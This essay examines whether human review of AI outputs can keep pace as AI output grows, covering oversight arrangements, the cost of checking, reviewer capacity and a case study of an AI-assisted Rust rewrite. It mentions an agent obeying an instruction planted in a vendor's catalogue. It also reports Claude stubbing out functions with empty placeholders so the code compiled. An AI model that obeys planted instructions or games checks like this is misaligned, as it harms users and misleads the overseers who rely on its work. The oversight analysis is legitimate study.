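# Human Review of AI Outputs: Lasting Safeguard or Temporary One

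## What does a human in the loop do, and what would make that arrangement stable?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before its output or action takes effect. For example, a doctor is in the loop if software proposes a diagnosis and the doctor decides whether to act on it, and a programmer is in the loop if they must press a key before an AI system can run a command. The idea predates present-day AI and has roots in aviation, where pilots supervise automatic flight systems, in the debate over autonomous weapons, and in machine learning, where people label the data a system learns from. It has since become the usual answer to the worry that AI makes mistakes. Makers of chatbots tell users to check important answers, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

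Human review protects people only while checking is quick and cheap compared with the harm it prevents, and critics argue that this stops being true as AI produces more work, and more complicated work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the present arrangement "dynamically unstable". Judging that claim requires care because the phrase "human in the loop" covers very different practices. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers use the phrase much as advertisers use green imagery, to make a system sound safe without explaining what anyone oversees.

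### In, on and over the loop

Arrangements for human oversight differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system does not act. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission wrote in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), "Decisions cannot be exercised without affirmative actions by the human." With a human on the loop, the system carries on by default while a person watches and can step in. With no human involved, as when a shop's website recommends products, the system acts and no one can override it.

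Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. A widely used scale of automation levels shows why the difference matters. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, so nothing goes ahead if the reviewer falls asleep. At level six, the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, so a sleeping reviewer lets everything through.

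"Over the loop" is used less consistently. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop". Baum and Laux apply "on the loop" even to a person who only sets the system's limits in advance or only reviews its record from time to time. It is clearer to call that person "over the loop", because they can change what the system does later but cannot stop what it is doing now. In Baum and Laux's example of automatic emergency braking, no driver could veto the braking in time, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. Stock exchanges similarly fix in advance how far prices can move before trading halts.

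### Three jobs with one name

People in the loop also do different kinds of work. Some approve an action before it happens, some check a finished output, and some give feedback that developers use to train the next version of a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own) now do all of this at once. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) reported that technology companies also meant different things by the phrase. OpenAI's agent Operator, for instance, handed control back to the user when a website required a password or payment details, while other firms used the phrase to mean that an employee reads the AI's final work.

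An ordinary session with a coding agent shows how the jobs differ. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and edits software on a programmer's machine. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation gives an example prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The programmer can refuse or agree, and when agreeing can also turn off further questions about commands of that form or hand later approvals to an automatic mode.

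Answering the prompt takes a second or two, and the prompt gives little information. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project has filed under the name "test", so a programmer who wants to know what will happen must open another file. The option to stop further questions saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. The programmer has then moved, with one keystroke, from being in the loop to being over it for that family of commands.

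When the agent finishes, the programmer reads the diff, a line-by-line list of what changed, and decides whether to accept it into the product. Unlike approving a command, this means judging whether the code does what somebody wanted, which may take minutes or most of a day. A wrongly approved command can delete files at once, whereas there is still time to catch a wrongly accepted change before it goes live. After that, it may go unnoticed for months until a customer runs into it.

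The third job is barely visible on the screen. If the programmer refuses an action and types a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues, which helps only in that session. A developer who gathers approvals and refusals from many users can also train a later model on them. This may improve future systems, but it doesn't stop a faulty change today, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that approvals from tired reviewers would then count as evidence of good work.

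Recent versions of Claude Code no longer start in Manual mode. By default, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or look hostile, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it made the change because this is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. Programmers therefore no longer check individual actions by default, but they can still read the finished diff.

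### What a reviewer needs

To prevent harm, a reviewer needs usable evidence about the output, the skill to judge it, time to act before the harm occurs, and the authority to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines head scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and attaches a probability. To check that probability, a clinician needs to see the scan and know how to read it. The clinician must also read it before the treatment decision is made. If hospital procedure sends the patient wherever the software directs, the clinician's objection has no effect even when it is correct.

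The list adapts one from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), whose conditions are causal power (the ability to make a real difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority corresponds to causal power, which a reviewer lacks if the stop button does not work. Evidence and skill together provide epistemic access. Self-control and intentions concern the reviewer's state and affect all four requirements. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving cars through uneventful shifts may have every tool and still lose concentration, and a reviewer who stands to gain from the output's approval may not want to find a fault.

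The earliest of these worries was about time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people may not understand how machines do a task until long after the machines have finished it, so human criticism of them "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A competent, well-informed reviewer with full authority to act can therefore still be too late.

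Having a person in the loop therefore does very little to ensure oversight. Baum and Laux describe an employee who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without looking. That employee is in the loop in the strict sense, since nothing happens without the click, but oversees nothing. Gaube and colleagues add that such a role can itself do harm, because it makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and gives everyone else the impression that someone is in control.

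### Stable and transient arrangements

Human review is stable if these conditions still hold as AI grows more capable and more widely used, without ever larger efforts to restore them. It is transient if they hold only at present levels of volume and difficulty. A stable arrangement can include regular upkeep, so a hospital that retrains its radiologists every two years at a steady cost could have one. A software company that must double its reviewers every year to keep up with its own agents does not have a stable arrangement, even if its reviewers carefully read every change it ships this year.

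Human review can remain adequate while the gap between what AI can do and what people can control widens, as long as its safety margin doesn't run out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that safeguards in general may start with a comfortable margin and keep an adequate one as the gap grows, and that a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe all along.

Human review can be withdrawn because people no longer need it, or it can stop working while they still do. The charge that review is temporary concerns the second case, which is more serious. The interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) illustrate the first. Almost all the practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would then "incrementally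 release the human" as confidence in the system grew. By contrast, in one defence project described in the interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes. A law of that kind can keep a human reviewer in place indefinitely, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer still catches errors, which is necessary for stability in the sense used here.

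### The argument that review is transient

Parts of this argument are decades old. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of automated industrial plant, observed that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. The irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that the designers brought in the machine because it was more reliable or cheaper than the operator, then asked the operator to make sure it worked. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, similarly argued that machine learning's failures make human involvement necessary, but that slowing it to human speed removes much of the reason to use it. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* also started from the problem that human time is expensive and human answers are slow, and proposed consulting a person on only a small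 random share of decisions.

Put together, and with the recent economic work added, the argument has five premises:

1. Review protects people only if it catches enough errors, in time, for less than the harm it averts.
2. The volume and complexity of AI output grow faster than reviewers' capacity to check it.
3. Reviewers do not improve to match, and may get worse.
4. Aids to reviewers do not remove the need for human checking.
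5. Organisations deploy AI anyway.

The verification window therefore closes. This window is the period, or the set of tasks, in which human review meets the condition in the first premise. Catalini and colleagues think the early commercial successes of AI fell inside it because a person can verify chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds. On their account, the window closes task by task, as agents take on longer work with higher stakes.

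The argument for the claim about growth is that more computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of producing output, while checking depends on human hours and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was good. The claim about reviewers goes back to Bainbridge. Mitchell and colleagues put it most sharply, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who mostly watch a system lose the skills they would need to correct it. Catalini and colleagues add a slower mechanism. If AI does the routine work that juniors learn from, there will be fewer experts later to do the checking.

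The last two premises each rule out a way to avoid the argument's conclusion. The first way is to give reviewers better tools, such as explanations, automatic tests, or scalable oversight (methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not check unaided). Proponents of the argument reply that a person must still judge whether the tools are right, and that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. The second way is for organisations to release only what somebody has properly reviewed. The use of AI would then slow to the pace of review and the window would stay open, but organisations would forgo the work AI could otherwise have done. The fifth premise is that organisations will not wait for review, because competitors gain by not waiting.

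Some of these claims are conceptual and others are empirical. The condition that review must catch enough errors, in time and at an acceptable cost, is conceptual. It defines when review is worth having as protection, so no experiment could refute it, though whether a particular hospital or software team meets it has to be measured. The claims about growth, reviewers' abilities and deployment are empirical claims about rates and behaviour, and they could be true of software but false of radiology. The premise about aids is partly empirical and partly conceptual. How many errors a tool catches can be tested, but whether a person who relies on the tool's result is still checking the output, or has only moved the checking elsewhere, depends partly on what counts as human review.

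Mitchell and colleagues accept most of this argument and set out the objections they expect. People may adapt to agents as they once learned how far to trust search engines, which would undercut the claim that reviewers fail to improve. Better tools and more transparent systems may do what reviewers cannot, which would undercut the premise about aids. AI may also become so well aligned with what people want that vigilant oversight is no longer necessary. Someone who holds this last view could accept every premise without being worried, because there would be so little harm left to prevent that review would not be worth the effort and dropping it would make nobody less safe.

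## When is checking an AI output worth its cost?

Checking an AI output is worth the cost if, on average, the check prevents more harm than it costs. This is the first premise of the argument that human review is temporary. Writing the premise as a formula shows which facts about the AI, the reviewer and the work determine whether review is worthwhile.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an AI output is faulty with probability p, and a reviewer who looks at a faulty output catches the fault with probability q, the detection rate. Each fault that nobody catches causes a loss L. A check then prevents p·q·L of harm on average. (If it costs something to fix a fault once caught, L is the loss minus the cost of the fix.)

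The check costs c in the reviewer's time, whether or not there is anything to find. Reviewers also sometimes reject sound outputs, which someone must then redo or defend. If such false alarms cost f on average per sound output, they add (1 − p)·f to each check, because a share 1 − p of outputs is sound. A check therefore pays when

p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·f

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company uses AI to process invoices. The AI gets 2% of them wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error costs $500. A five-minute check costs $5, and there are no false alarms. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per invoice, so it pays. If a better model gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong, the same check saves $2 and no longer pays. The break-even error rate is 1.25%. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects one in fifty correctly processed invoices, and each rejection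 costs $50 to sort out, false alarms add about $1 to the average cost of a check and raise the break-even rate to about 1.5%.

Higher stakes can make review worth its cost even when the AI and the reviewer stay the same. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, examined a system that passes some cases to a person. When a missed case cost 5 units, using the reviewer cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). At 10 units it cost 19% less, and at 100 units 78% less. Those figures assume a perfect reviewer. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, the best policy sent that person 36.8% of cases instead of 44.0%.

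### Fewer errors per item, more harm in total

Now suppose that while the invoice company's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, its volume rises from 1,000 items a day to 10,000.

| Per day | 1,000 items, 2% faulty | 10,000 items, 0.5% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 20 | 50 |
| Expected harm with no review | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Residual harm if people review everything | $2,000 | $5,000 |
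| Cost of reviewing everything | $5,000 | $50,000 |

At first the company reviews everything, and $2,000 of harm a day gets through. Later it would have to spend $50,000 a day to prevent $20,000 of harm, so it stops reviewing and $25,000 gets through. Each decision makes sense on its own, yet daily harm is now more than twelve times as large. It grew by a factor of 2.5 because there are ten times as many items and each is a quarter as likely to be faulty. Ending review multiplied it by another five, because reviewers had been catching four of every five errors.

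The company's spending on review changes abruptly at the break-even error rate of 1.25%. Just above that rate, the company spends $5 per item on review and the remaining errors cause $1.25 of harm per item, while just below it, the company spends nothing and errors cause $6.25 of harm per item. The total is the same, but without review all of it falls on whoever the errors hurt.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a similar example. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Errors increase whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Naito argues that where mistakes are severe, the standard should be the absolute number of serious failures. That is reasonable for deaths or wrongful convictions, but it leaves out the benefits of the extra output. In the invoice example,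 harm per invoice rises only from $2.00 to $2.50, and the company processes ten times as many.

### How long to look, and how to know the error rate

A reviewer who looks for longer will usually catch more, so the detection rate is partly a choice. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed a fault falls exponentially with time, so checking is most productive in the first minutes.

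On that assumption, an invoice reviewer who catches 80% of errors in five minutes would catch about 38% in ninety seconds. At an error rate of 1%, the five-minute check costs $5 and saves only $4, but the ninety-second check costs $1.50 and saves about $1.90. Below an error rate of about 0.6%, even the briefest check costs more than it saves. Reviews can therefore get shorter before they stop altogether, and a manager who sees that a person still looks at every item may not notice that the person now catches less than half the share of errors they used to.

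Lijo concludes from the model that a better AI speeds up reviewed work but doesn't reduce the faults left in it. In the paper's example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to undo if it slips through. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, a reviewer who spends the best amount of time on each draft always lets through faults at a rate of about 0.85%, because better drafts get shorter checks. Quality improves only once the AI's error rate falls below that level, when the reviewer has stopped checking. The exact result depends on the assumption that detection follows an exponential curve. With other curves, the rate of missed faults changes as the AI improves.

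The reviewer's skill also matters. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The gain from checking is again the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the value of a fix, minus the cost of the check. The value of a fix accounts for the work of redoing the task and the chance that the worker gets it wrong too. In this model, a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can determine whether a worker checks the AI's work or accepts it unread. Accepting it unread can be rational given the worker's own costs, which may differ from their employer's, so it doesn't require laziness or bias.

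All these calculations require someone to know the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer is wrong about it, using an AI model to check short financial briefs against company filings. The model's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. When correctly told that 2% were faulty, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. When correctly told that 10% or more were faulty, it always checked everything. When Lijo told it that 3% were faulty and the true figure was 30%, a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test shows how much harm a mistaken estimate of the error rate can do even when the reviewer finds every error it looks for, but it is weak evidence about how people behave because it used one AI model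 following time estimates in its instructions.

A company learns the error rate by checking outputs. By Lijo's rule of thumb, the invoice company would need about 240 consecutive error-free checks to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.25%. The result would apply only to that kind of task. A company that stops reviewing because a new model scores well on a benchmark hasn't established that the model's error rate on the company's own tasks is low enough to justify stopping.

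### Errors that repeat

The break-even condition also treats each output as separate, which is often wrong for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes an imaginary purchasing agent that reads vendors' catalogues and places orders. One vendor's page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A person who caught the first order would have prevented all forty losses, so L for that check is much larger than the loss on one order.

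The book turns this into a small cost model. If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions, each error does more harm as the unreviewed share grows. Suppose the expected harm starts at 80% of the cost of a review. Without spreading, the cheapest policy is to review nothing, but with the amount of spreading the book assumes, it is to review about 92% of actions. These numbers are illustrative, and the book says nobody has yet estimated them for a real deployment. Still, a firm that estimates harm one output at a time will tend to stop reviewing too early.

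### Enough reviewers, soon enough

A check can be worth its cost and still not happen because nobody is free to do it. One person can do at most 96 five-minute checks in an eight-hour day, so the invoice company needs about 10 reviewers for 1,000 items a day and about 104 for 10,000. If its error rate had stayed at 2%, checking every item would still have been worth the cost at the higher volume, because $50,000 of review would have prevented $80,000 of harm. But the company would have had to find another 94 people who could do the job.

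Even 104 reviewers would not be enough in practice, because work does not arrive evenly. Suppose one reviewer averages 12 checks an hour, with items arriving at random and some taking longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time an item spends waiting and under review is one hour divided by the gap between checks per hour and arrivals per hour. If 6 items arrive an hour, the average is 10 minutes. If 11 arrive, it is an hour. At 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Short waits therefore require reviewers to be idle for part of the day, which looks wasteful to anyone trying to cut costs. A shared queue for the whole team reduces the idle time needed but doesn't remove it.

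If a person must approve each output before it takes effect (in the loop), a backlog increases the delay each check causes. If a person monitors the system and can step in (on the loop), a backlog means they catch fewer faults in time, for example before a payment goes out.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising powerful AI, distinguishes between having too little money for enough checks and having checks arrive too late. It argues that people working on AI safety think too much about actions no human could ever understand. More often, it argues, a person could understand an action after long study, but the system will take far too many actions for anyone to study each one. For example, someone reviewing an AI's change to a large program may need to read the surrounding code, the tests and the record of what the AI did. A company might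 be able to afford that for one suspicious change but not for every change.

When reviewers are scarce, their wages understate the cost of a check. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a programmer who rechecks a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile part. The cost c should then include the harm that the same five minutes could have prevented elsewhere, and a check worth doing at $5 may not be worth doing once that harm is added. This is one reason to review only some outputs.

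An organisation can also make the work wait for the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

### Can capacity keep up?

Naito argues that because reviewers' capacity is limited, adding staff can only postpone the failure of review. On this account, review is genuine only while reviewers have enough time to give every output the attention it needs. Beyond that point, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. Naito cites research on patent offices, which found that when promotions reduce the hours examiners have per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average.

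Naito then compares growth in the reviewing load with growth in staff. If AI makes submissions easier to produce, the load may grow by a steady percentage each year, while an office that hires and trains people adds perhaps the same number of reviewers each year. Percentage growth eventually overtakes any fixed yearly addition. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which the load exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years. Even permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore favours limits on how much each person may submit.

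Naito acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about capacity. If capacity grew by the same percentage as the load, the load would never overtake it. Naito doubts that this can happen, because people take years to train and AI assistance speeds up a reviewer only by some limited factor. The claim about training is hard to dispute, but the one about AI assistance is much less secure, since tools that improved every year would also raise capacity by a percentage each year.

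The argument also applies only to fields where errors are severe, no mechanical test can settle whether an output is correct, a person or organisation must answer for mistakes, and anyone can submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit that description. A hospital whose own doctors use AI to diagnose patients does not, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses. Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the argument shows what follows if load outgrows capacity, but not when that will happen at any particular institution.

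### Three meanings of "cheap"

People who call review cheap may mean that it costs less than the harm it prevents, that it costs less than doing the work, or that staff have time for it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when the others are false.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, reports that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves, worth $361 at typical wages, and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review an AI's version. Review was therefore much cheaper than having a person do the work, but it cost more than a hundred times as much as a GPT-5 draft, which cost less than a dollar. As Lijo points out, even if drafts were perfect and instant, a 109-minute review would keep the process from being more than about 3.7 times as fast as an expert working alone, so a firm that wants a larger gain has a reason to cut the review.

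An $86 review that catches 80% of errors is worth its cost only if the expected loss from an unreviewed output is above about $108. The loss may be that high for a legal contract but not for a slide presentation. *GDPval*'s cost estimates can't establish whether review is worthwhile, because they leave out catastrophic mistakes, which are often the best reason to review. Staff time also limits review, since one expert could do only about four such reviews in an eight-hour day.

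Review can also be worthwhile when it takes longer than the work itself. A programmer might change two lines of a pacemaker's software in a minute, and a colleague might spend a week making sure that the change is safe. The week is justified because an error could kill a patient. Catalini and colleagues observe that a person can verify a chat answer or a short piece of code in seconds. This shows that staff have time for the check, but not that it prevents enough harm to be worthwhile. Nor does it show that longer work isn't worth checking because the check takes more time.

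### What would have to change for the window to close?

The break-even condition does not depend on the volume of outputs. Growth in volume alone can't make a check not worth its cost, although it can exhaust the supply of reviewers, make their time more expensive or force them to rush. Anyone who argues that rising volume will end the period when human review is worthwhile must also show that organisations cannot, or will not, add enough review capacity.

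A falling error rate can make checking no longer worth its cost, even when there are enough reviewers. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $5 check by a perfect invoice reviewer would save only $2.50 on average. Ending review for this reason is less alarming than ending it for lack of staff, because each output is safer than before, although total harm may still rise. It is far from certain, however, that error rates will fall enough. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a similar rule for factories, under which a firm should inspect either every part or none, and hoped that firms would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. In 1985 Papadakis, who worked on quality and inspection in manufacturing, analysed several factory cases that followed the rule. In several of them, processes had not improved enough even after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

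Dropping review is more dangerous if outputs have become harder to check but still contain errors. At the original 2% error rate, the invoice check costs more than it saves if it catches fewer than half of the errors or takes more than eight minutes. The company would then have good reason to drop the check even though the AI was no safer than before.

A larger loss from a missed error can offset all of these changes. After the error rate falls to 0.5%, the five-minute check is worth its cost again if a missed error costs more than $1,250. If AI takes on work that needs ten times as long to check, and the error and detection rates stay at 2% and 80%, the check is worth its cost as long as a missed error costs more than $3,125. Longer tasks often carry higher stakes. Where the stakes grow as fast as the checking time, review remains worth its cost, but the supply of people able to do it may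 run out.

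## How much AI output is there to check, and where has review already fallen behind?

The argument that human review is temporary assumes that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to check it. Researchers have measured the length of tasks AI can complete. They know less about how much work AI produces in total, and even less about how long people spend checking it.

### How long a task can AI complete?

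The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

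The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put one model's horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to METR having few very long tasks and often having to guess how long people would take to do them. Timing two experts as they each attempted fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work.

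In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

A horizon measured on test tasks may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, reviewers at these companies face many short outputs that often fail, and few that replace days of work. They would have less to read per output, though their total reading may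 not fall.

### Does a longer task take longer to check?

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. Checking a 27-hour task then takes 2.7 hours. A year later, AI could complete 270-hour tasks, and each check would take 27 hours. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues and that checking always takes the same share of the task's length.

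A tenth is close to what Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, where 16 programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output on tasks that took about two hours. In *GDPval*, reviewing an AI's version of a seven-hour professional task took 27% as long as doing the task. At that rate, a 27-hour task would take more than seven hours to check. The studies covered different kinds of work, so they don't establish that longer tasks need proportionally more checking. Becker and colleagues' programmers also worked alongside the AI and corrected it as they went, whereas *GDPval*'s experts received a finished product.

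Checking time probably depends more on the kind of task than on its length. A programmer may spend 27 hours tracing a crash to two faulty lines, but a colleague with a test that reproduces the crash can confirm in minutes that the fix worked. Someone reviewing new payment software that took 27 hours to write has far more to read and must also consider how each part affects the others, so checking time could grow faster than the software does. METR's data can't show which pattern is more common, because METR times people doing tasks, not checking them.

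The time horizon does show that checking matters most on the longest tasks. On tasks at its 50% horizon, a model fails half the time, which is 25 times the error rate in the earlier invoice example. Few companies could accept such work unchecked. A company that wants to spend less on checking can give the model shorter tasks, which it fails less often.

Progress has also been fastest where machines can do much of the checking. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can test answers automatically and train models on the results. Software output can therefore grow very quickly without the need for human judgement growing at the same rate. When METR gave models the more open-ended task of designing new tests of AI, people had to judge the designs because no automatic test could. METR's staff found none of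 them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A million lines in eleven days

In one software project, AI produced far more code than a person could read. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, was written mostly in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The new version added just over a million lines and went into Bun's main code after 11 days, with one engineer in charge. This account comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by that engineer, Sumner (2026), who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic.

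SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems. Its *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* advises reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Even at 500 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour days. In 11 days, Sumner could have read about 4% of the new code if he had done nothing else. Bun would have needed about 23 full-time reviewers to read all of it in that time.

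Sumner relied on several other checks:

- The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects many mistakes in how a program handles memory. It reported about 16,000 errors in the first draft, and copies of Claude worked through them.
- Bun already had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one type of computer, it ran about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.
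- At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
- Sumner read the translation guide and much of the code next to the original, made sure that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

Most of the work in Bun's Rust rewrite was checking and repair. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and that none of the code compiled. Getting it to compile and pass its tests took most of the remaining nine days. Machines did most of that work, so it took little of the engineer's time.

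The human reviewer's role changed too. At one stage Claude made code compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders, which left a program that didn't work. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, rather than correcting the placeholders one by one, and the problem stopped within hours. In the terms used earlier, Sumner was over the loop for most individual changes and in the loop for the decision to merge.

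The checks did not catch everything. Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and others may turn up later. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the line, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive, along with a step the program needs. The fault didn't appear in the developers' test version, and a careful human reader might have missed it too. The new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the old one.

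Bun was an unusually easy case because the old program showed what the new one should do, and the team had spent years building the tests. A company that asks AI for a new product has no old program to compare it with and no existing tests. It can have AI write the tests, but then someone must judge whether they check the right things.

A second rewrite was less extreme. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. At 500 lines an hour, one engineer could not have read all the code in either project, but three people reading full time could have kept up with GitHub's.

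### What is happening in ordinary programming teams?

AI now writes much of programmers' everyday code. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code. These percentages don't show how much more code there is to review. The total amount of new code doubled if engineers wrote as much by hand as before, but it may also have stayed the same, leaving them no more to review.

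*The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) measured volume more directly, using records from more than 10,000 developers. On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more changes, and each change took 91% longer to get through review. The records show when a review starts and ends, not how long anyone reads. Reviewers' workload would have almost quadrupled if they had spent all of that time reading, but much of the increase could be waiting, which would still suggest that reviewers have little time to spare. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways.

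Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article about the work of Catalini and colleagues, that companies often ship code that nobody has fully reviewed, but gives no figure. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026), which covered 1,149 developers and managers, found that only 48% always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, the step that records a change in a project. Committing is an early step, so a colleague may still review the code before it reaches users. The survey also found that 38% thought AI-written code took more effort to review than a colleague's. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits from the impression that too little checking happens.

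The best evidence that people still control the volume of AI output comes from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). As long as most changes need a person, people's time limits how many the company can make. But an engineer can steer a change without checking it, for example by telling an agent to try a different approach and then accepting the result unread. The time people spend on each change could also shrink while the 88% stays the same.

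A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means that AI helps build its successors, and the article describes systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models. Such help can speed up research while people remain involved in most changes, so the two statements are compatible.

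People also have to stay involved when the results are poor. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. However much output such models produce, an employer still needs someone to find what is wrong and either fix it or redo the task.

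### When the backlog isn't caused by checking

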